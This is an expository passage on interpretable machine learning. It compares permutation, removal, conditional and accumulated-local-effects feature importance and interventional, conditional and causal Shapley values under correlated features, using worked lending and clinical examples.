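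It is also possible to borrow from the black box. A GAM with terms for pairs of features can be nearly as accurate as a more complicated model if it has the right pairs, but with 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to choose from. A foundation model can help to find them. The analyst asks it for predictions on four versions of the same applicant, with and without each of two problems, and calculates

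(risk with both) − (risk with only the first) − (risk with only the second) + (risk with neither).

For the two imaginary lenders described earlier, whose models use missed payments and high card balances, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 at lender A and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 at lender B. Therefore, only a readable copy of lender A's model needs a term for the pair.

The analyst can also fit the GAM to the foundation model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, a technique called *distillation*. The predictions contain less noise, which makes weak patterns easier to see. A borrower with a 20% risk of default either defaults or doesn't, so the recorded outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around the true risk. If the foundation model's estimates are typically off by 0.05, their error is one-eighth as large. However, the foundation model may make the same mistake about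 many similar borrowers, and the GAM would then copy it, so the analyst still has to test the GAM on real outcomes.

A distilled GAM differs from the surrogates that Rudin objects to, provided the lender uses it to make decisions. The black box then has no further role, so it no longer matters whether the GAM matches it. But if the foundation model's advantage comes from combinations of five or six features, a GAM built from single-feature curves and pairwise interactions can't reproduce that advantage.

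A foundation model can also produce the GAM itself. Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained one, *GAMformer*, on artificial tables to output a GAM's curves in one pass, and reported that the resulting models were about as accurate as other leading GAMs. This makes readable models quicker to build but does not close the accuracy gap with the best black boxes.

### Images and language

Interpretable models give up much more accuracy outside tabular data. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a reader would learn nothing from a graph of its effect, and a model that added up such effects would recognise very little. Language has the same problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

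Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured part of the loss of accuracy for language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers, a type of language model, while forcing most of the connections between the models' parts to be zero. They then removed everything that a model did not need for one simple task, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. What remained was small enough to follow. In the quotation mark task, one part detected the opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a third carried that information to the end of the text.

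The parts of a sparse model needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer of similar ability. But the sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, and making a model sparser at a given size made it less capable. The researchers had not found a way to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections. Even in the models they could understand, a person could follow only the few connections used for one narrow task, whereas the reader of a five-line scorecard can follow the whole model.

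## What shuffling or removing a feature measures when features are correlated

A lender that keeps a black-box model for its extra accuracy still needs to know which features the predictions depend on. The most direct way to find out is to shuffle or remove one feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. Different ways of doing this can rank the same features in opposite orders when the features are correlated.

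In the artificial example, the outcome is X1 + X2 + 0.7 X3 plus noise with a variance of 4, and the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.9. If a model has learned this equation exactly, its error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) is 4, all of it from noise.

### Three ways to score a feature

*Permutation importance*, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is

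(error after shuffling the feature's values among the cases) − (error before shuffling).

Shuffling gives each case another case's value of X1. The old and new values are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the difference between them has a variance of 2. The prediction changes by that difference, which raises the error from 4 to 6, so X1 scores 2.00, as does X2. X3 has a coefficient of 0.7, so its score is 0.7² × 2 = 0.98.

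This calculation doesn't use the correlation between X1 and X2. For any linear model that fits properly, permutation importance is twice the feature's variance times its squared coefficient, so it measures how strongly that particular model responds to the feature. Another model, 1.9 X1 + 0.7 X3, predicts nearly as well (its error is 4.19), but in that model X1 would score 7.22 and X2 zero.

*Removal importance*, or LOCO (short for "leave one covariate out"), is

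(error of a model trained without the feature) − (error of a model trained with it).

Without X1, a new model must estimate it from X2. The best estimate is 0.9 × X2, so the new model is 1.9 X2 + 0.7 X3. The error rises by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance of the part of X1 that X2 does not predict. Removing X2 instead would raise the error by the same amount. The other features do not predict X3, so removing it raises the error by its whole contribution, 0.7² = 0.49. X3 therefore scores about two and a half times as much as X1 under removal, though it scored about half as much under shuffling.

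This measures how much information a feature adds to all the others. A clinic that measures X2 would lose little by dropping the test for X1, but that doesn't mean it can drop both. Removing both increases the mean squared error by the variance of X1 + X2, which is 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.9) = 3.80, ten times the sum of their separate scores.

*Conditional permutation importance* has the same formula as permutation importance, but the analyst shuffles the feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. For X1, the analyst swaps values between patients with the same X2. Their X1 values differ only in the part that X2 does not predict, which has a variance of 0.19, so the difference between two patients' values has a variance of 0.38. X3 still scores 0.98 because no other feature predicts it.

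| Increase in error | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 7.60 |
| Shuffling among similar cases | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 7.60 |
| Removal and retraining | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 3.80 |

Here the conditional scores are exactly twice the removal scores. A model retrained without X1 uses its best estimate of X1 instead, whereas conditional shuffling adds another patient's deviation to that estimate, which introduces a second error of the same size. The two methods measure the same thing and rank the features identically. None of the three methods shows what would happen to a patient if a doctor changed X1, unless the equation also describes causes.

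### Cases that could not exist

These calculations assume a model that predicts correctly for any combination of features. A real model is trained only on combinations that occur, and ordinary shuffling creates others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status among patients tests a model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Using a model to predict cases far from its training data is called *extrapolation*.

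When two features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one of them often produces pairs of values that are rare in the original data. In the artificial example, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of cases before shuffling and about 34% after.

Extrapolation does no harm to a linear model that has learned the true equation, because the equation holds everywhere. A random forest has no such equation, and each of its trees instead predicts the average outcome of the training cases that reach the same end point. Hooker and Mentch gave an example in which the outcome depended only on one feature, x1, but a second feature, x2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Some trees split on x2 because it was nearly as good a guide to the outcome as x1. This hardly affected predictions for real cases. But a shuffled case with a low x1 and a high x2 had no similar training cases, so a tree might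 use an average from either the low or the high end of the data, depending on where it had split. The forest's predictions therefore changed when x2 changed, which made x2 look important.

That score is right in the narrow sense that the forest does respond to x2 in those regions, but this doesn't help a lender, because no real applicants will fall in them.

Their main simulation had ten features, with coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Five of them, x1 to x5, had a coefficient of 1, so they should have tied in importance, and they did when all ten features were independent. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5 in both random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The order stayed correct for linear models. In a variant of the simulation, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak,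 but only reduced it when it was strong.

Altmann reproduced the reversal from the worked example in an actual forest in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*. Four features had equal effects on the outcome, and Altmann raised the correlation between two of them in steps from 0 to 0.99. At high correlations, the correlated pair ranked first in importance by shuffling but last by removal. At 0.99, removing either member of the pair made almost no difference to the error.

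Shuffling a feature is safe with a linear model only if the model is correct. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with terms for pairs of features to house prices in Boston. Always predicting the average price would give a mean squared error of about 84, the variance of the prices. Shuffling a single feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's error by about 220. This made the model far worse than always predicting the average, because the pair terms multiplied values that never occur together. Shuffling only among similar cases raised the error by 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, probably because it averages outcomes it has already seen and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

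In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, an expanded version of the 2019 paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) advise against ordinary shuffling and recommend methods that require additional modelling.

### What counts as the right answer

Researchers who agree that shuffling can mislead disagree about what the correct score is. Hooker and Mentch judged scores against the model's coefficients, so x1 and x3 should tie. Borgonovo and colleagues used the same ten features but treated the conditional score as correct. That score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for x1 when its correlation with x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts x1 below a feature with half its coefficient. The alternatives that Hooker and his co-authors recommend, such as removal, would also fail to reproduce the coefficient order they used to judge shuffling.

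In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) consider these low scores as worrying as extrapolation. As the correlation between two features approaches 1, both conditional scores approach zero, however much the model relies on the features. In the artificial example, X3 would outrank X1 and X2 under removal even if its coefficient were only 0.45.

Most of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of the score is clear. If a lending model penalised missed payments heavily but could have used a correlated feature instead, a score near zero for missed payments would mislead a refused applicant. But a clinic that wants to save money on tests needs a low score for any test that other features can replace. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* makes a similar point about random forests, where a high score for a feature with no effect of its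 own is "not outright wrong", though people used to regression coefficients may not expect it.

### Shuffling among similar cases in practice

Few patients have exactly the same values for all other features, so an analyst has to decide which ones are similar enough to swap. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, used the forest's own trees. For each tree, their method

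1. finds the values at which the tree splits the features correlated with the one being scored;
2. divides the cases into cells at those values;
3. shuffles the feature within each cell;
4. records how much accuracy falls on cases the tree did not train on.

The score is the average over all trees.

Strobl and colleagues explain that ordinary shuffling breaks both a feature's link with the outcome and its links with the other features, and a high score can come from breaking either one. For example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher death rates, but the association disappears among hospitals whose patients are equally ill. Shuffling complication rates only among those hospitals would show that the rates add little to the prediction.

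They tested the method on an outcome that depended on six of twelve features. Four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent features had coefficients of the same sizes. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. The conditional method gave the two strongest correlated features almost the same scores as their independent counterparts, but it still scored correlated features with small or zero coefficients too high.

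Strobl and colleagues regard this near-tie as a success. But if the shuffling had been exact and the forest had learned the true equation, the strong correlated features would have scored only about 13% as much as the independent ones, because the other three correlated features predict most of each one's variation. The cells were probably too wide to hold those other three fixed. The method reduced the distortion in this test, but its scores fell between the ordinary and conditional ones, which makes them hard to interpret.

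Narrower cells would contain fewer cases to swap. The method is also slow. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes it as effective on datasets of up to about 500 cases but impractical on much larger ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues use a method that doesn't need cells. They convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. In the ten-feature test, this gave nearly correct conditional scores for linear models and neural networks, and more variable ones for forests. The method guarantees realistic cases only if the features depend on each other in a particular way, known as a Gaussian copula, which excludes, for example, two features whose values together trace a circle.

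Removal avoids unrealistic cases, but the analyst has to train another model for every feature. The FICO loan data would need 23 extra models, and a gene study might need thousands. Analysts often save time by tuning the full model and reusing its settings, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that those settings may not suit the models with a feature removed. Tabular foundation models make removal easier because the analyst can delete a column and run the same network again. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations, these models on average estimated the size and order of the removal scores more accurately than boosted trees did.

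### An accurate model with no important features

Shuffling can also make every feature look unimportant. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a random forest to tell malignant from benign breast tumours. The forest classifies about 97% of test cases correctly. But shuffling any one feature lowers training accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the changes in test accuracy look like chance.

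The features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which all measure size, and the forest spreads its reliance among them. Suppose a model adds up ten nearly identical measurements, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1. Shuffling one of them raises the squared error by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. Shuffling all ten together, so that each case receives another case's complete set, raises it by about 2.00. Counting only right and wrong answers makes small changes even harder to detect, because a slight shift in predicted risk rarely changes the diagnosis. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a similar finding by the statistician Bradley Efron, who used gene measurements from prostate cancer patients to show that a feature can score low when other combinations of features also predict the outcome.

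Scoring correlated features as a group solves this problem. The analyst can shuffle the group as a block, as in the last column of the table above, or remove it and retrain. Shuffling X1 and X2 together keeps each patient's pair of values intact, so it creates no impossible pairs. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's balance, limit and utilisation as one block, which has the same advantage.

A group score does not show which member of the group matters, and someone has to choose the groups. Group scores also work best when features in different groups are nearly independent, since shuffling one group can still create impossible combinations with features outside it. If income is correlated with credit limit, and credit limit with the number of accounts, there may be no natural way to divide them into groups.

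scikit-learn takes a more drastic approach. The tutorial clusters features by their correlations, keeps one from each cluster and trains a new forest, which is still about 97% accurate. This forest is simpler, and its importance scores are easier to interpret. But the person running the program picks the cut-off for clusters by eye, and the code then keeps whichever feature comes first in each. A reader who saw a high score for radius could easily conclude that perimeter was irrelevant, when the analyst had merely discarded it.

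### A test for unreliable scores

Foote and Krizanc's test, TRIP, helps people decide whether they need one of the slower methods. The analyst adds a column of random numbers before training a forest. After shuffling a feature, the program measures how far each altered case is from the training cases that determine its prediction, which are those in the same leaves of the trees. It repeats this after shuffling the random column, which is independent of the rest of the data. If shuffling the feature moves cases significantly farther from the training data than shuffling the random column does, the forest is extrapolating and the feature's score is suspect.

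In simulations with 500 cases, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002, so chance could hardly explain the extra distance. The median p-value for each independent feature was above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features whose values formed a circle, although their correlation was zero.

Another simulation had two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, whereas conditional shuffling ranked them first. TRIP flagged all six correlated features. When Foote and Krizanc lowered the correlation in one block to 0.25, that block's scores were only slightly inflated and its p-values were mostly above 0.3.

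TRIP can warn of a problem but does not supply a better score. It also fails on tables with many features, because the distances between cases all become similar, and its power fell as the number of features rose from 10 to 250. To reduce the number of features in data on 12,600 genes from prostate cancer patients, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 genes that varied most and combined them into seven weighted sums. The test could then separate some of the more correlated sums from the rest, though not decisively with only 34 test patients. The importance scores would also describe combinations of genes, which doctors may find harder to use than a score for one gene.

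### Changing a feature by small steps

Zhu and Apley's method, *accumulated local effects*, measures the same thing as ordinary shuffling but uses inputs close to real cases. To score X1, it divides the feature's range into short intervals with equal numbers of cases. For each case, it calculates how much the prediction changes when X1 moves from the bottom of its interval to the top and the other features stay fixed. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. The running totals form a curve showing how predictions change with X1, and the importance score is the curve's variance over the cases.

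In the artificial example, each step in X1 changes the prediction by exactly the width of the interval, so its curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. The variance of that curve, which is X1's score, is 1.00. X2 also scores 1.00 and X3 scores 0.49. None of these scores depends on the correlation. They are half the scores from ordinary shuffling and rank the features in the same order. When features interact, a single average curve can hide part of the effect, so Zhu and Apley also join the individual changes into many curves and take the variance across all of them.

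One comparison of shuffling with accumulated local effects used neural networks with two nearly identical features that mattered about equally. Each of the 100 networks was trained on a new sample of 200 cases. Both methods were about right on average, but the shuffling scores varied two to four times as much from network to network, relative to their averages. The most uneven pair of scores was 0.20 and 0.93 from shuffling, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 from accumulated local effects.

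The method needs no retraining and, according to Zhu and Apley, is much faster than shuffling. Its main weakness is with jagged models such as forests and boosted trees, whose predictions can change abruptly over a short interval. One version of the score for combined effects counts this noise as importance, so Zhu and Apley designed a second version to smooth it out. The choice of intervals can also matter. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from accumulated local effects, and one depended heavily on the intervals and was far from their true values. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as independent features with equal coefficients, which is what Zhu and Apley want from a score but differs from the conditional scores that Borgonovo and colleagues took as the truth.

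### Removing the correlation during training

All the methods so far leave in place any tendency the original model has to rely on irrelevant features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) shows how strong that tendency can be. The outcome was X1 + X2 plus noise, and three other features were irrelevant. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5, while every other pair of features had a correlation of 0.8. On average over 1,000 runs, a random forest's built-in importance scores, which add up how much each feature's splits improve the fit, were higher for all three irrelevant features than for X1 or X2.

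The covariance of X1 with the outcome is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but for an irrelevant feature it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, because that feature is correlated with both of the real ones. A tree that chooses one feature at a time will therefore use an irrelevant feature for its first split.

Their remedy, losaw, gives more weight to rare combinations of feature values. Before evaluating a split on X1, the program weights the cases so that X1 is no longer correlated with the other features. It gives more weight to patients with a high X1 and a low X2, and less to those with high values of both. It recalculates the weights for each candidate feature at each split. A version for neural networks reweights the cases in each small training batch. In simulations, the weights consistently improved importance scores, and the forests often predicted better on new data with different correlations.

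Reweighting may let a few unusual cases dominate the calculation, so the model effectively learns from a smaller sample. A setting controls how small that sample may become. Allowing a smaller one makes it easier to identify the real features but lowers predictive accuracy. The method also produces a new model, so a lender cannot use it to explain refusals by its existing model. It can only give more weight to combinations that exist in the data. If no patient has a high X1 and a low X2, reweighting cannot separate the two features' effects.

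## How Shapley values divide credit among correlated features

Shuffling and removal measure how much a feature matters over many cases, but a refused applicant wants reasons for a single prediction. Shapley values are the best-known scores for that purpose. They rest on a mathematical proof, but when features are correlated, they can give nearly half the credit to a feature the model never uses.

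### Sharing out one prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who earn money together should divide it when their contributions overlap. In a predictive model, the features take the place of the people, and the amount to divide is the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The Shapley value of feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of

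[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that feature i adds when it joins the features already known.

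Suppose a lender's average applicant has a 10% risk of default. The expected risk rises to 25% if we know only that an applicant has missed payments, to 20% if we know only that the applicant has a high card balance, and to 45% if we know both.

| Order | Missed payments add | High balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 15 points | 20 points |
| High balance first | 25 points | 10 points |
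| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 15 points |

The two values add up to 35 points, the whole gap between 45% and 10%.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four requirements, which *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) calls efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and additivity. Efficiency means the shares add up to the total. Symmetry gives equal credit to features that always contribute equally, and the dummy player requirement gives no credit to a feature that never changes v. Additivity means that if v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under those two.

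The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The FICO loan data have 23 features and therefore about 8.4 million sets, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

### Filling in what is missing

All four requirements concern v, but Shapley's proof doesn't specify which v to use. A model that needs an applicant's income and age can't make a prediction from income alone, so to calculate v for income, the software has to supply ages and average the resulting predictions. For an *interventional* Shapley value, it draws the ages from everyone in the comparison group, whatever their income. For a *conditional* value, it uses only the ages of people with this applicant's income.

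The interventional and conditional methods give the same result when the features are independent, but they can differ when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 for the case being explained. When only x2 is known, the interventional method averages over all values of x1 and gives an expected prediction of 0, while the conditional method uses the correlation and gives 0.9.

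| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction knowing neither | 0 | 0 |
| Knowing only x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the conditional column, x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.45. So x2 gets almost as much credit as the feature that determines the prediction, even though the model doesn't use x2.

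The same steps give a formula for any model of the form b1x1 + b2x2 with normally distributed features on this scale. If their correlation is ρ, someone who knows only x1 expects x2 to be ρx1, so v is (b1 + ρb2)x1. Someone who knows only x2 expects (b2 + ρb1)x2. Averaging over the two orders gives these conditional values:

- for x1: b1x1 + (ρ/2)(b2x1 − b1x2)
- for x2: b2x2 + (ρ/2)(b1x2 − b2x1)

The interventional values are b1x1 and b2x2 whatever the correlation. In the conditional values, correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with coefficients of 2 and 3 and both features equal to 1. The interventional values are 2 and 3. The conditional values are 2.45 and 2.55 when the correlation is 0.9, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

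Conditional values can also move further apart. In the artificial example, X1 and X2 each have a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For a patient with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the interventional values are 1 and 0, but the conditional values are 1.45 and −0.45. X2 is average, but its conditional value is negative because someone who already knew X1 would have expected X2 to be about 0.9. A conditional value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, so it depends on what could already be inferred from the other features.

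### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional values using an even simpler case, in which two yes-or-no features are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional values give each feature 0.25, although the model doesn't use the second. This is consistent with the rule that a dummy gets nothing, because the rule applies to v, and under the conditional method v changes when someone learns the second feature. But people who read an explanation care whether the *model* depends on that feature.

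Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real income from the number the lender types into the model. Real income may have a complicated causal relationship with age and default, but the typed number clearly causes the model's output. Explaining the output means asking how it would change if the lender typed a different number and left the other inputs alone. This corresponds to the interventional version of Shapley values, which can be calculated without knowing what causes default.

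The creators of SHAP defined their scores with conditional expectations but approximated them by treating the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is better than the definition, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" the approximation.

In 2019, Kjersti Aas and colleagues were already estimating the missing features' conditional distribution. According to Chen and colleagues, they used several methods, such as assuming a multivariate normal distribution. Christopher Frye and colleagues objected that interventional values rely on a model's predictions for impossible cases, the same extrapolation problem that affects shuffling. An applicant's $9,000 card balance might be combined with someone else's $3,000 limit and 20% utilisation. A boosted-tree model will still make a prediction for this impossible borrower, and that prediction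 will affect the real applicant's scores. Conditional values avoid such borrowers, but only if the analyst can estimate how all the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate also affect the scores.

Conditional values can be useful because they credit features the model doesn't use. A lender's model might exclude gender but still predict differently for men and women because it uses features correlated with gender. Gender's interventional value would be zero for every applicant, but its conditional value could reveal the difference. Chen and colleagues point this out but add that there are other ways to find stand-ins for an excluded feature, such as checking correlations directly.

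Chen and colleagues tested both versions, which they think suit different purposes. In the lending test described earlier, which applied logistic regression to LendingClub loans, following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster. This result was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional value.

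Their second, more informative test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that drops many features, and found that conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional values did. A lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and discards the rest, which may include the gene that affects the response. Conditional values give some of the credit back to the discarded genes.

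Interventional values did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features. Tuning and fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who wants to spread credit among correlated genes may therefore do better to choose a model that shares weight among them than to calculate conditional values.

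Chen and colleagues also cite a harsher view from Kumar and colleagues (2020), who suggested that having two versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as explanations. The objection has some force, because a refused applicant probably expects an unused feature to score zero and also expects the lender to compare them with people who could exist. Interventional values guarantee only the first, and conditional values guarantee only the second. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much applies to both versions, since neither shows how much the risk would fall if the applicant paid off a card.

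### Using knowledge of causes

Both versions give every order of the features equal weight, though a doctor may know that some orders make more sense than others. A patient's inherited genes can affect how far a tumour has spread, but not the other way round. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses *asymmetric* Shapley values, an idea from Frye and colleagues, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. With genes, disease stage and age, for example, three of the six possible orders put genes before stage, and each gets a weight of one third.

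The method was developed for data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genetic measurements often add little accuracy to a model that already includes ordinary clinical features. If the genes affect survival by making the disease more advanced, disease stage will already carry much of their information, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the genes don't matter.

We can use the earlier numbers to see how far this can shift the credit. Suppose a model uses only disease stage, a single genetic score has a correlation of 0.9 with stage, and both features equal 1.

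| | Genetic score | Disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Asymmetric | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All three rows describe the same prediction from the same model. The asymmetric row is reasonable for someone studying what causes the disease, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses. It also depends on the assumed causal order, so if the analyst wrongly put stage before the genes, stage would get all the credit and the genes none.

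*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another way to use causal knowledge, and its results for a linear model with two features help explain the dispute. If the features are correlated because they share a hidden cause, the causal values equal the interventional ones. If each feature influences the other, they equal the ordinary conditional ones. So an analyst who wants scores to reflect real-world causes can't choose between the two versions from the correlation alone. For example, two blood markers raised by the same inflammation could be as strongly correlated as two markers that raise each other, but the two pairs could need different scores.

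### What the scores cannot reveal

Some objections to Shapley values do not depend on correlation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an applicant can learn from a score which way to change a feature. In a small example of the difficulty, two lenders predict default from credit use alone, and their applicants are spread equally over four levels of use.

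| Share of credit limit used | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at lender A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Risk at lender B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. An applicant who uses 60% has a Shapley value of +5 points at both lenders. Cutting use to 40% would lower the risk by 10 points at lender A and raise it by 10 points at lender B.

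Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for any scoring method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Second, when a model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Interventional Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack the second when features are correlated, as the score of 0.45 for an unused feature shows, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

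The setting must also meet two conditions. The comparison group must include cases outside the small range of changes that the applicant is considering, and the type of model must be flexible enough for its predictions to vary freely outside that range. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

Under these conditions, suppose someone uses a feature's score to judge whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases. Then

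(share of rising models judged correctly) + (share of falling models judged correctly) ≤ 1,

where each share is the one that the person can guarantee for every model of that kind. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the score adds nothing to what can be guaranteed.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the scores are more reliable for the models people actually train. They proved that for one family of simple curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and moved features up and down by a tenth of their range. SHAP was close to guessing at whether an increase would raise the prediction and at which features made little difference. On simple tabular data, LIME and the model's slope at the input being explained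 could do better. The experiments did not include boosted trees, the usual black-box model for loans.

Despite the theorem, a Shapley value of +5 is still correct as a statement that this applicant's risk is five points above average, but it is a mistake to read it as advice on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and looking at the model's new predictions. A lender with one refused applicant and 23 features could try 20 values of each with only 460 predictions.

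*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result, this one for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the group as a whole, which also helps when importance is measured by shuffling features.

### Credit for features that make no difference

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have raised a different objection in a series of papers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can score zero although it determines a prediction, while another gets credit although it is irrelevant to it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, where all four combinations are equally common:

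| Model output | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, regardless of x2. Yet when both features are 1, x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has 0.25. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from its average of 0.75 to 1, but learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Learning x2 first raises the expected output by 0.5 and learning it second changes nothing, for an average of 0.25. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal.

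Such cases also occur outside small, unusual tables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues give examples with smooth, continuous outputs. These results don't show how often the problem occurs in models that people use.

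Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP, that it has contributed to significant discoveries and that researchers had cited the original paper more than 34,000 times by May 2025. They reply, fairly, that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence is that SHAP's critics and defenders are answering different questions. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Shapley values describe what moved the expected prediction away from the average, and in the table, learning that x2 is 1 does raise it. But an applicant who saw a score of 0 for x1 would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that x1 had no bearing on the result.

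Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing v with a function that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, x1 then gets all the credit. This works well for a yes-or-no decision such as a refusal, but less well for a predicted risk. In a linear model, guaranteeing the exact output requires knowing every feature with a nonzero coefficient, so all those features would get equal credit, even if one coefficient were a thousand times another. The analyst can avoid this by ignoring small changes in the output, but must then decide what counts as small.

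The researchers compared the top five features under their scores and SHAP's on 11 datasets, measuring agreement from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises, between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees, and zero for a neural network that recognized handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two scores, which is too strong for the decision trees but reasonable for the boosted trees. Since the methods measure different things, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is misleading.

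### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can also use Shapley's formula to rank features over a whole dataset, for example by letting v(S) be the variance in the outcome that the features in S can explain. In the artificial example, X1 explains 3.61 (1.9²) on its own and adds 0.19 once X2 is known, for an average of 1.90. X2 also gets 1.90 and X3 gets 0.49. The total is 4.29, which is all the variance that the best model can explain. Under removal, X1 and X2 scored only 0.19 each and ranked below X3.

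Zhu and Apley object to making scores add up in this way. If X1 and X2 had a correlation of −0.9 instead, their effects would nearly cancel out in most patients, and each would score just 0.10, even though the model would still respond to each as strongly as before. A hospital that relied on these scores and found a treatment affecting only X1 would badly underestimate how much the prediction could change.

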